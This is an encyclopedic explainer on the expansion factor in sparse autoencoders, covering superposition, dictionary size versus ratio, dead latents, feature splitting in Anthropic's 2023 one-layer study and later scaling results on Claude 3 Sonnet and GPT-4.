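# The expansion factor in sparse autoencoders: dictionary size and feature splitting

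## What the expansion factor measures

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. Each hidden unit in the SAE represents one part, and the expansion factor is the number of hidden units divided by the length of the input vectors. If a layer of the larger network produces 512 numbers for each word it processes, an SAE with 4,096 hidden units has an expansion factor of 8. Researchers usually set the ratio well above 1 because of the hypothesis that a layer can represent more concepts than it has dimensions.

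### Neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it produces a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. In some layers, each number is the output of one neuron. It is often hard to interpret these layers by finding out what makes each neuron respond, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text, and knowing that it is active then reveals very little about the token. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

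A neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to more than one feature, even when the layer has no more features than neurons. A feature here is a property of the input that the model represents, by hypothesis as a direction in the space of activation vectors. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two features lie exactly along two neurons and both directions are then rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, and reversing the rotation recovers both features. In a layer like that, an analyst needs to find only as many directions as there are neurons, so an expansion factor of 1 would be enough.

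Superposition is the stronger hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, using directions that overlap slightly. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. But *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. The drawback of using them is interference, since one active feature looks like faint activity in every feature whose direction overlaps with its own.

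Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how rarely the features occur. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, in which two features share a single number. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. The first adds 1 to the number and the second subtracts 1, so a positive value means the first is present and a negative value means the second is. This fails only when both are present and cancel out, which gives an expected squared error of 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and ignoring the other gives an expected squared error of p. For features present 1% of the time, the error is 0.0002 if they share the number and 0.01 if one is ignored.

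Elhage and colleagues showed that networks learn such arrangements without being instructed to. They trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were almost always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. These were toy networks with features that the researchers supplied, so the results show that superposition can happen, but not how much of it a real language model contains.

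If a layer holds more than n features, standard data analysis tools cannot recover them all. Principal component analysis, for example, returns at most n directions. Bricken and colleagues first tried training models with too little simultaneous activity for superposition to form, but the neurons were still polysemantic. A neuron that fires for either of two features can improve a language model's next-token predictions more than a neuron that fires for only one. So they left the model unchanged and looked for a larger set of directions after training.

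### The autoencoder step by step

Write x for the activation vector and n for its length. Write m for the number of units in the autoencoder. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, call these units latents, to keep them apart from the features that the model itself represents; Anthropic's papers use "feature" for both. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns the n numbers of x into m latent activations:

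z = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

Here E is a matrix with m rows and n columns, b is a list of m learned offsets and c is a list of n learned offsets. Each row of E scores how well the vector matches one pattern. ReLU replaces every negative score with zero, so z contains no negative numbers and, after training, very few positive ones. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector:

x̂ = Dz + c

D is a matrix with n rows and m columns. Column i is the decoder direction of latent i, the vector that this latent adds to the reconstruction x̂ in proportion to its activation. The m columns together are the dictionary. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following quantity small, on average, over a large sample of activation vectors:

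loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latent activations multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher sets. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use hundreds of latents on every token, and none of them would need to mean anything in particular.

For example, let n = 2 and m = 3. Suppose the three decoder directions have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, each row of E equals the matching decoder direction, and the offsets are zero. If x is twice the first direction, the three scores are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU removes the two negative scores, which are only interference, and the decoder returns x exactly. If x is the sum of the first two directions, the scores are ½, ½ and −1, so the right two latents are active but the reconstruction is half the size of x. Three directions can therefore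 fit in two dimensions as long as few of them are active at once.

The same case shows a side effect of the L1 penalty. If one latent with activation a has to rebuild a vector of length 2, the loss is (2 − a)² + λa, and the best value of a is 2 − λ/2. The penalty pulls every active latent below the value that would give the best reconstruction. Partly for this reason, later designs control sparsity in other ways. TopK autoencoders keep the K largest activations on each token and set the others to zero. JumpReLU autoencoders, used in *Gemma Scope*, learn a threshold for each latent and penalise the number of active latents directly.

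Training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder directions. To prevent this, Bricken and colleagues fix every decoder direction at length 1, while *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each latent's share of the penalty by the length of its direction. E and D can also share one matrix, as in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), which halves the memory. Bricken and colleagues keep two matrices because they found that when several latents have similar decoder directions, their encoder rows point further apart, which helps distinguish the latents.

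The encoder is deliberately weak. Recovering m numbers from n, with m larger than n, is possible only because most of the m numbers are zero, and doing so exactly is computationally hard. Stronger iterative methods exist, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these might recover structure that the model's own layers could not access, since those layers are about as simple as the encoder.

### Ratio and size

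The expansion factor is m/n, where m is the number of latents and n is the length of the activation vector. The dictionary size, or width, is m alone. Cunningham and colleagues define the ratio as a setting, R, and multiply n by it to get m. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with expansion factors from 1 (512 latents) to 256 (131,072 latents) on a layer of 512 neurons.

People often confuse the expansion factor with the dictionary size, but across models a higher expansion factor does not always mean a larger dictionary. Three other works illustrate this. *Llama Scope* (2024) is a collection of SAEs for Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) studies a network that plays the board game Othello. *ELROND* (2026) applies SAEs to an image generator and decomposes gradients (the signals that show how to adjust a network), whereas the other two decompose activations.

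| Work | Vector length n | Dictionary size m | Expansion factor m/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, main dictionary | 512 | 4,096 | 8 |
| *Llama Scope*, smaller dictionaries | 4,096 | 32,768 | 8 |
| *From States to Dynamics* | 512 | 8,192 | 16 |
| *ELROND*, one of six sizes | 2,048 | 32,768 | 16 |

An expansion factor of 8 can mean 4,096 latents or 32,768, depending on the width of the model's activations. In *Gemma Scope*, a suite for Google's Gemma 2 models, a dictionary of 16,384 latents has an expansion factor of about 7.1 on the 2-billion-parameter model and about 4.6 on the 9-billion-parameter model. For some well-known dictionaries, the ratio is not public. Templeton and colleagues give the sizes of their Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, which run to millions of latents, but Anthropic has not disclosed the size of the model.

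Even within one model, the expansion factor depends on which vector the autoencoder decomposes. Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer, the standard design for language models, with a single layer. Its residual stream, the vector that carries information forward, has 128 numbers. Its block of neurons, the MLP layer, expands this to 512 numbers and then writes its result back to the residual stream. The researchers trained the main dictionary on the 512 neurons, so its 4,096 latents give it an expansion factor of 8, though they are also 32 times the size of the residual stream. The difference matters when comparing studies because much of the later work decomposes the residual stream. Relative to the residual stream, the 8× dictionary of 2023 is as large as the 32× dictionaries in *Llama Scope*.

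### What a larger ratio costs

The encoder and decoder matrices each hold mn numbers. The offsets add only m + n, so an SAE has about 2mn parameters. Bricken and colleagues give the example of an MLP layer 10,000 neurons wide with a 100-fold expansion. Here m is 1,000,000, so the SAE has 2 × 1,000,000 × 10,000 = 20 billion parameters. Their own main dictionary had about 4 million.

Substituting m = rn, where r is the expansion factor, gives 2rn². At a fixed expansion factor, doubling the length of the activation vector quadruples the number of parameters in the autoencoder. Keeping the ratio constant as models grow takes much more compute, and Bricken and colleagues listed it as an open question whether the best ratio stays constant. For the same number of latents, a shorter vector needs fewer parameters, which is a reason to choose it. An SAE with 4,096 latents on the 128-number residual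 stream of Bricken and colleagues' model would have a quarter as many parameters as the one they trained on the model's neurons, even though its expansion factor would be four times as high. Templeton and colleagues cite this saving among their reasons for working on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet.

Larger dictionaries need more training computation as well as more parameters. For a fixed vector length, this computation grows with the number of latents times the number of training steps, and larger dictionaries tend to get more steps because many of the features they might learn are rare. Lieberum and colleagues trained their 16,384-latent SAEs on 4 billion tokens and those with about a million latents on 16 billion. The whole suite, with more than 400 SAEs in its main release, used over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3, and about 20 pebibytes of disk space for stored activations.

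### A budget for the dictionary

Besides the layer and the data, the person training an SAE mainly chooses m and the strength of the sparsity pressure, which is set through λ, K or an equivalent. Researchers report the resulting sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active on a token. Google's newer suite lets users choose both width and L0. *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the page for one of the models covered, lists widths of 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1 million latents, with target L0 values from 10–20 at the low end to 60–150 at the high end. L0 is far smaller than m; in a dictionary of a million latents, 50 may be active on any given token.

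Training determines the rest, including the decoder directions and how many of the m latents ever activate. A latent whose score is negative on every input contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so it receives no gradient from the main loss. Researchers call a latent dead if it never activates over a large sample of tokens, and alive otherwise. Templeton and colleagues used a sample of 10 million tokens. Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents by resetting them at four points during training to match activation vectors that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

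*ELROND* shows that m limits the number of latents in use but doesn't determine it. The paper trained six SAEs on the same 50,000 gradients, with 32 active latents per input. As the expansion factor rose from 1 to 32, the dictionary grew from 2,048 latents to 65,536, while the number that activated on at least one input grew from 1,497 to 9,228. Their share of the dictionary fell from 73% to 14%. The paper settled on an expansion factor of 1. These percentages are a poor guide to language models trained on billions of tokens, because the sample is small, it comes from a single concept ("monster"), and the largest dictionary had more latents than there were gradients.

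For the same reason, m cannot measure how many features the model has. The model's designers fix n, and the researcher picks m before training starts, but the number of features is unknown. Under the superposition hypothesis, the number of features divided by n is greater than 1. The expansion factor has the same denominator, but it does not estimate that ratio because its numerator, m, is a setting the researcher chooses.

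Counting only the live latents still does not give the number of distinct features. *Gemma Scope* contains more than 30 million latents, but Lieberum and colleagues warn that many probably overlap. They trained separate SAEs on successive layers, and SAEs of several widths on some layers, so the total can include the same feature of the model many times.

Adding latents can also lower the loss where no extra features exist. Shi and colleagues describe a test in which Makelov and colleagues built artificial data from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions and counted each cloud as one feature. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best possible dictionary of two latents, at every penalty strength up to about 7. Presumably the additional latents fit some of the random scatter within each cloud. Activation vectors from a language model do not form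 round clouds, and the test does not establish that SAEs trained on them behave this way. But it does show that the size of the dictionary with the lowest loss can't be taken directly as the number of features.

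## 2023: feature splitting in a one-layer model

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues reported that a larger SAE often has several narrow latents where a smaller one trained on the same neurons has a single broad latent. They called this feature splitting. It may happen because the larger dictionary separates features that the smaller one lumped together, or because it adds latents for combinations of features that the model represents separately.

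### Six dictionaries for one layer

The researchers chose a one-layer transformer partly because a small model probably has fewer features, so a dictionary of practical size might cover all of them. This choice also made each latent's effect on the output easier to measure. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities. In a one-layer model, the neurons affect the logits almost linearly, so the researchers could calculate which next tokens each latent makes more likely. The SAE isn't trained on these effects, so they provide a useful check on what a latent means.

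*Towards Monosemanticity* studies a one-layer transformer that the researchers trained on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. They then ran it on 40 million passages and recorded the 512 neuron outputs at 250 tokens in each, which gave 10 billion activation vectors. Each SAE trained on about 8 billion of these vectors. The main comparison uses six dictionaries, from 512 to 131,072 latents, with the L1 coefficient fixed. Varying the coefficient too could have changed the latents for reasons unrelated to dictionary size.

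Most of the detailed analysis concerns the dictionary with 4,096 latents. One researcher rated how interpretable its latents and the original neurons were, without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for neurons.

### One base64 latent becomes three

Base64 is a way of writing computer data as text, using letters, digits and two symbols. In the 512-latent dictionary, one latent is active on all base64 text. In the 4,096-latent dictionary, three latents cover the same text. One responds mainly to letters, another responds mainly to digits, and the third follows no obvious rule. The 16,384-latent dictionary has many more latents for base64.

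The digit latent makes sense because of how the tokenizer divides text. The letter and digit latents have nearly the same effect on next-token scores, except that the digit latent gives much lower scores to digits. The tokenizer merges two adjacent digits into one token, so it splits "Bq89mp" into "Bq", "89" and "mp". If the current token is a single digit, the next one will not be a digit. This is true even in random base64 strings, so a model can predict them better if it distinguishes digits from letters.

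The third latent responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces, and this gave the researchers a clue to what the latent represented. Base64 can encode any data, including ordinary text. When they decoded the passages that activated each latent most strongly, only the third latent's passages contained readable ASCII text (plain letters, digits and punctuation). The researchers had not expected the model to make this distinction, so they are less likely to have read it into the data.

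To see whether such latents recur, the researchers trained a second transformer from a different random starting point, along with a matching dictionary. The letter latent's activations had a correlation of 0.85 with those of its closest counterpart in the second dictionary. Across the dictionary, the median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The researchers suggested that where the correlation was low, the two dictionaries may have split the same features differently, or the two models may have learned different features.

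Splitting can also leave gaps in what a latent detects. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the main Arabic latent is active. Yet this latent is inactive on several examples of the common prefix "al-" ("the"). Another Arabic latent is active on exactly those examples, so an analyst who checked only the main latent would miss them.

### Matching latents across sizes

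To trace splitting more systematically, the researchers linked broad latents to narrow ones by comparing their activations with cosine similarity. This measure is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 when they have no overlap. They calculated it twice for each pair of latents, once using only the tokens on which the first was active and once using only those on which the second was. They drew a link if the higher value exceeded about 0.4.

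Suppose a broad latent has activation 1 on 100 tokens, and a narrow latent has activation 1 on ten of those tokens and 0 elsewhere. Their cosine similarity is 10/(√100 × √10), or about 0.32, over the 100 tokens, which is too low for a link, but it is 1 over the ten tokens. Taking the higher value therefore links a narrow latent to a broad one that contains it, even if it covers only a small part of the broad one's range. The researchers chose the threshold to keep the diagram readable, so the exact number of links has no special meaning.

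They applied the method to three latents for technical text in the 512-latent dictionary. One is most active on the word "the" in mathematical prose and makes words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to follow. The related latents in the 16,384-latent dictionary are more specific:

| Subject of the text | Next words the latent makes more likely |
|---|---|
| Machine learning | dataset, classifier |
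| Abstract algebra and topology | quotient, subgroup |
| Gravitation and field theory | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

Larger dictionaries also distinguish "the" from "a", which tend to come before slightly different nouns.

The researchers found that latents both split and merge from one dictionary size to the next. The links between broad and narrow latents therefore don't form a tree, as they would if splitting were simple subdivision and each narrow latent were linked to exactly one broad latent. For example, a latent for "the" in physics could overlap with both a broad latent for "the" and a broad latent for physics.

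Feature splitting complicates an earlier way of judging dictionaries. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* compared decoder directions across dictionary sizes and found that latents tended to have either a very close match or a poor one. It treated the close matches as a sign that there was a particular set of features to find. But a broad latent that splits may have no close match in a larger dictionary, even if it describes something real.

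### Latents for a single token

Small dictionaries also contain latents that activate on every instance of one token and on nothing else. One activates on the token "P" at the start of words such as "Pattern". Bricken and colleagues found this strange, because the model can learn which tokens usually follow "P" without using these neurons.

The researchers attributed it to feature splitting. They argued that the model has many features for "P" in different contexts, each with its own effect on the next token, and that 512 latents are too few to separate them. Larger dictionaries did contain various context-specific "P" latents, which the researchers found by inspecting examples, not with the similarity measure.

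A control experiment suggests another source for some single-token latents. The researchers shuffled the transformer's weights, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an SAE on the resulting activations. This SAE had even more single-token latents than the one trained on the real model, so such latents can arise from the text alone. The researchers could make little sense of its other latents, so the control doesn't explain the context-specific "P" latents.

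### The conjecture of an idealized set

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary would return some idealized set of features. Many of these would fall into groups of features with similar directions. A smaller dictionary has too few latents for all of them, so it covers each group with one or a few broader latents.

*Towards Monosemanticity* argued that similar features should have similar directions because they affect the output in similar ways. For example, a model might have several features for periods in different contexts. Most would make a space and a capital letter more likely to come next, so they would need similar patterns of neuron activity. An SAE with only one latent for the whole group could give it a direction near the middle of theirs and reconstruct all of them fairly well.

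The conjecture also explains two results that first looked like faults. If it is right, the single-token latents are groups that a small dictionary had not separated, and the three base64 latents are members of one group that a larger dictionary had separated.

If the conjecture is right, choosing the "correct" number of latents matters less than it seems, because a dictionary that is too small still gives a usable summary. *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025), a doctoral thesis that reprints the study, describes dictionaries of different sizes as different "resolutions" for understanding the same object. This would help with large models, where a complete dictionary may take too much compute. An analyst could start with broad latents and use a larger dictionary only where the details matter.

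### One latent for each combination

One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context. A model has good reason to represent "die" separately in German, where it is an article, and in English, where it is a verb or noun. It is less obvious why a model would need different features for "the" in physics and "the" in mathematics.

Bricken sets out two hypotheses. The model may represent each combination, such as "the" in physics text, with its own direction. Or it may have one direction for "the" and another for physics, and the SAE may merge them because of how it is trained. In the second case, the larger dictionary would be finding combinations of features, not more basic ones.

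The L1 penalty favors merging "the" and physics into one latent. Suppose the model represents them as two perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. An SAE with a latent for each needs two activations of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions can reconstruct the same vector with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The reconstruction is equally good, so the merged latent has the lower loss.

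However, merged latents take up more of the dictionary. Covering 20 words in 20 subjects takes 40 latents if each word and each subject has its own, but 400 if each combination does. Only a large dictionary could have room for all 400. The number of narrow latents would therefore grow with dictionary size under this hypothesis too. The links between latents in dictionaries of different sizes would not form a tree, because each merged latent overlaps with both a word and a subject.

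Bricken and colleagues accepted that the penalty might push the SAE too far toward sparsity, but they thought the model really does give some combinations their own directions, because this allows sharper predictions. If "the" and physics only have one direction each, their effects on the next token's score add up, and addition can't produce some useful patterns.

For example, suppose the ideal change to the score of "universe" is +3 after "the" in physics, and 0 after "a" in physics or after either word in cooking. With separate directions for words and subjects, each change is the sum of a word's effect and a subject's effect. The changes for "the" in physics and "a" in cooking must then have the same total as those for "a" in physics and "the" in cooking, because both totals include each of the four effects once. The ideal totals are 3 and 0, so separate directions can't produce all four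 changes. A direction for "the" in physics can add 3 in that case and leave the other three unchanged.

This shows why a model might benefit from such directions, but not that it has them. The specific next words that the narrow latents make more likely don't settle the question either, because a latent that merged separate directions for "the" and physics would also make physics nouns more likely. Later work raised further doubts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) rejects the idea that SAEs yield one definitive set of units, and Shi and colleagues count the splitting of one feature into several latents among the method's failures.

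### Clusters in place of even spacing

Before this study, Bricken and colleagues based their picture of superposition mainly on the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, in which interference pushed features apart, so their directions were spaced roughly evenly. To compare this with the real model, Bricken and colleagues plotted the decoder directions from the three smallest dictionaries together, using a method that keeps similar directions close together. The directions formed tight clusters, including one for base64 and one for Arabic script, and latents from the larger dictionaries lay in the same places as those from the smallest.

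Related features may have close directions because they are often active together or because they have similar effects on the output. "Towards Monosemanticity" suggests that the second reason is probably more important. The digit and letter latents for base64 have close directions and raise the probability of almost the same next tokens. The earlier toy models included features that tend to occur together, but not features with similar effects on the output.

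*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) later showed that features' directions can cluster just because the features occur together. The researchers trained small networks to compress and then rebuild lists recording which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage. When the networks compressed the lists to 200 dimensions, the directions for related words, such as sports terms, formed clusters. With 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker, but they returned when the researchers added weight decay, a training penalty on large weights.

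Clusters help in this setting because interference between related words often matches words that do appear together. A passage that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas", so a faint signal for "Christmas" improves the reconstruction. Clusters also need smaller weights. The squared weights add up to about 10,000 if each of the 10,000 words has its own direction of length 1, but only about 200 if the solution relies entirely on shared patterns in 200 dimensions. The experiment does not test the explanation that Bricken and colleagues preferred, because these networks do not predict a next token.

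Bricken and colleagues also suggested that some features might be continuous, filling a curve or surface instead of lying along a single direction. Some of these would have no unique description as a finite list of directions, and the "correct number of features" would not be well defined.

### Rarer latents and the strong hypothesis

Each larger dictionary in the study contained more latents, including rarer ones, which suggested to the researchers that they had not found all of the layer's features. Some latents were extremely specific. In one of the larger dictionaries, a sequence of latents appears to reproduce part of a stock software-license phrase about "fitness for a particular purpose".

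Reconstruction also improved with dictionary size. When the researchers replaced the neuron outputs with the SAE's reconstruction, the 4,096-latent dictionary preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to next-token prediction, and the 131,072-latent dictionary preserved 94.5%. They warned that such percentages are probably too high, because they are measured against a model whose neurons have all been switched off.

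Rarity alone is weak evidence of new features. If a latent that is active on 1% of tokens splits into ten equal parts, each part is active on 0.1%, whether or not the model uses the distinction. Some rare latents also seem to be artifacts of training. In the 4,096-latent dictionary, 168 latents were dead and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million. The researchers could interpret almost none of these very rare latents. In large dictionaries with a strong penalty, the very rare latents often overlapped in frequency with the ordinary ones, and the researchers needed other measurements to tell them apart.

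A strong version of the superposition hypothesis holds that a model represents a finite, discrete set of features. If so, reconstruction error might fall quickly as a dictionary grows toward that number and then level off, making an "elbow" in the graph. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2024) describes a search for such an elbow in small networks that classify handwritten digits. The team found interpretable latents, often several for different ways of drawing the same digit, but no elbow. To get low error, they needed either many active latents per image or a dictionary about as large as the dataset.

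The latents supported the right answers. For example, a latent for one style of zero made the network more likely to answer "0". But the latents could also have represented groups of similar images. Anthropic reported the same pattern in its newer work on language models. It kept finding interpretable latents, but had no clear evidence that they were the "true features" or that it had found them all. Anthropic left open whether evidence for the strong hypothesis would emerge or whether features are just a useful abstraction.

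## 2024 onward: millions of latents and the returns to size

The largest dictionary of 2023 had 131,072 latents and was trained on a one-layer model's activations. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied the same method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. Their largest dictionary was 256 times as large, with about 34 million latents, but nearly two-thirds of them were dead.

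### Nominal size and live size

The researchers trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, all with the same L1 coefficient. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average. The percentages of dead latents below are approximate, and the live counts are calculated from them.

| Dictionary size | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.03 million |
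| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.73 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live latents. The second dictionary had 3.1 million more latents than the first and 1.7 million more live ones, a yield of 54%. The yield fell to 31% for the third, which had 29.4 million more latents than the second and 9 million more live ones.

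Templeton and colleagues expected better training to leave fewer latents dead, and OpenAI's work supports this. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a TopK autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and only 7% were dead by the same test of 10 million tokens. That leaves about 15 million live latents, more than in the Anthropic dictionary of twice the size. The dead latents in Anthropic's dictionary are therefore not a sign that the model was running out of features.

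OpenAI used two main methods to prevent dead latents. The encoder matrix started as the transpose of the decoder matrix, so each latent at first responded to the same pattern that it added to the reconstruction. The researchers also added a second training loss, which used a selection of dead latents to model the reconstruction error and so gave them the gradient they otherwise lack. Without such measures, up to 90% of latents died in OpenAI's tests.

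Because Claude 3 Sonnet's width is not public, outsiders can only guess at the expansion factors of these dictionaries. One reader assumed a width of 12,000, as in GPT-3, and got ratios from 83 for the smallest dictionary to 2,833 for the largest. The reader also thought the width could be as high as 30,000, which would lower the range to between 33 and 1,133. Counting only live latents lowers the largest dictionary's ratio by about as much. At a width of 12,000, it has just under 1,000 live latents per dimension.

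### Finer latents and new ones

A larger dictionary can divide what a smaller one already covers or cover something new. Templeton and colleagues found examples of both among the latents whose decoder directions were closest to that of a Golden Gate Bridge latent.

The smallest dictionary has one latent for San Francisco. The middle one has two, and the largest has eleven, each for something more specific. This is the feature splitting seen in the 2023 study, now in a large model. The two larger dictionaries also have a group of earthquake latents close to the San Francisco ones. The researchers found no counterpart nearby in the smallest dictionary, where the closest latents did not seem related to earthquakes.

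The San Francisco latents add detail, while the earthquake latents seem to add a new subject. But the researchers chose these examples from a few neighborhoods they explored, so we can't tell from them what share of the extra latents is of either kind. A later study, covered in the next section, tested this systematically. The earthquake subject may also not be new, since the smallest dictionary could have a broader latent elsewhere, such as one for natural disasters, that responds to earthquakes.

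### How common a concept must be

Templeton and colleagues also examined which concepts have their own latent. They gave Claude a short prompt that named a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that were most active on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each latent based on the text that activated it. A person then judged whether any explanation was specific to the concept.

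They ran this test on chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They chose names with few other common meanings and counted how often each appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a latent, unlike rarely mentioned ones. The chance that a concept had a latent rose smoothly with its frequency, and in all three dictionaries it passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one over the number of live latents.

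That frequency is a little less than one appearance per million tokens for the smallest dictionary and a little less than one per 11.7 million for the largest. A concept that appears once in 5 million tokens would therefore probably have its own latent in the largest dictionary but not in the other two. When the researchers multiplied each frequency by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided, which showed that the live count predicted coverage and that the nominal size would have been misleading.

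The researchers suggested a possible link to Zipf's law, a common pattern in which the nth most frequent item is about 1/n as frequent as the first. If an SAE gives latents to concepts roughly in order of frequency, one with ten times as many live latents should reach concepts about ten times rarer, as these SAEs did.

The rule implies that an SAE would need on the order of a billion live latents to represent a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. If 65% of latents were dead, as in the largest Anthropic dictionary, the nominal size would have to be nearly 3 billion. Even with no dead latents, the SAE would need about 20 trillion parameters for an activation vector of 10,000 numbers. If learning a concept takes 1,000 occurrences, the training data would also have to grow to a trillion tokens.

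These frequencies describe text, and the SAEs were trained on text much like Claude's own training data. The experiment therefore can't show whether Claude represents rare concepts less distinctly or the SAE saw too few examples of them. If the SAE saw too few examples, an analyst interested in a rare subject could train it on more text about that subject instead of enlarging the dictionary.

### Missing latents and missing information

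Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents in the largest dictionary for only about 60% of the boroughs. They took this as a sign that the model has many more features than they had found.

That conclusion assumes that the model represents each borough as a separate feature. The model might instead identify some boroughs through combinations of other features. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which could be specified by one latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State. The test would count neither as a New York City latent, but the reconstruction would still contain the information.

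The model can also contain information that the reconstruction leaves out. The three SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activation vectors, and some knowledge of boroughs could lie in the remainder, which was as much as 35%. Failing to find a latent for something is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't know about it.

### Scaling laws

With a fixed amount of computation, a larger dictionary leaves room for fewer training steps. Templeton and colleagues trained many SAEs with different combinations of dictionary size and training steps, and recorded the lowest loss for each amount of computation. That loss fell roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in computation multiplied it by about the same factor. The best numbers of latents and training steps also grew as power laws, with latents growing somewhat faster. They used these trends to choose how long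 to train their largest dictionary.

Gao and colleagues fixed the number of active latents, K, so their results separate reconstruction from sparsity. They measured the error on a scale where always guessing the average activation vector scores 1. For GPT-4 they fitted a formula in both the dictionary size m and K. With K set to 50, it becomes approximately:

error = 1.68 × m^(−0.18) + 0.19

The first part shrinks slowly as the dictionary grows. Doubling m reduces it by about 12%, and halving it requires a dictionary about 46 times as large. The second part does not depend on m. If the formula holds at these sizes, going from 1 million latents to 32 million would lower the error only from about 0.33 to 0.26. Gao and colleagues had not expected a nonzero floor. They suggested that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, such as noise with no pattern for a dictionary to learn.

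Even the improvement in the first part is hard to interpret. With more latents to choose from, an SAE can describe each vector more precisely with the same number active, even if the latents mean nothing. In the extreme case, an unlimited dictionary with K = 1 could assign a separate latent to every possible direction, which would reconstruct every vector perfectly without explaining anything. Partly for this reason, the researchers also used other tests. In GPT-2 small, an older and much smaller model, they looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer in each of 61 classification tasks, and larger dictionaries generally did better. But many of the activations they sampled at random, especially in GPT-4, still did not fit a single clear meaning.

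Training took less data than the frequency rule would suggest. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed before the loss stopped improving grew as about m^0.65, so ten times as many latents took about 4.5 times as many tokens, or less than half as much data per latent. Gao and colleagues pointed out that this trend must break eventually, because the data per latent would otherwise approach zero.

With K fixed, SAEs on larger models in the GPT-4 family also needed more latents to reach the same error, and adding latents reduced the error less. When the researchers replaced the original activations in GPT-4 with the reconstruction from their 16-million-latent SAE, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. The same SAE scored 98.2% on the measure used in the 2023 study, whose baseline is a model with these activations switched off.

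### The aim of finding every feature

Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. They had no estimate of the total and were unsure whether looking for a complete set was the right way to frame the problem. They expected that finding every feature in every layer with existing methods would take much more computation than training Claude. They concluded that the field needed far more efficient algorithms.

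Anthropic has since moved away from this goal. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team historically focused mainly on fully understanding models' mechanisms. Over the year to December 2026, it shifted substantially toward work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models and investigating why they misbehave. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

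### When latents pile up on common features

A very long list of rare features would explain why each increase in dictionary size brings a smaller improvement. The extra latents might also go to features the dictionary already covers. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this could happen.

They are concerned with feature manifolds, the continuous features that Bricken and colleagues had suggested might exist. For example, a model might represent the day of the year as a position on a circle. A few latents can reconstruct the circle roughly. With more latents, each can cover a shorter arc, which lowers the loss a little further. When the researchers trained SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling until dozens of latents covered it.

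In their model, each latent serves one feature, and training distributes the latents so as to minimize the total loss. Two exponents determine the result:

- α describes how quickly features become rare. The ith most common feature appears with a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), so a larger α means a steeper drop.
- β describes how quickly extra latents stop being useful on one feature. The loss on a feature with k latents is proportional to 1/k^β, so a small β means that the loss keeps falling slowly as latents accumulate.

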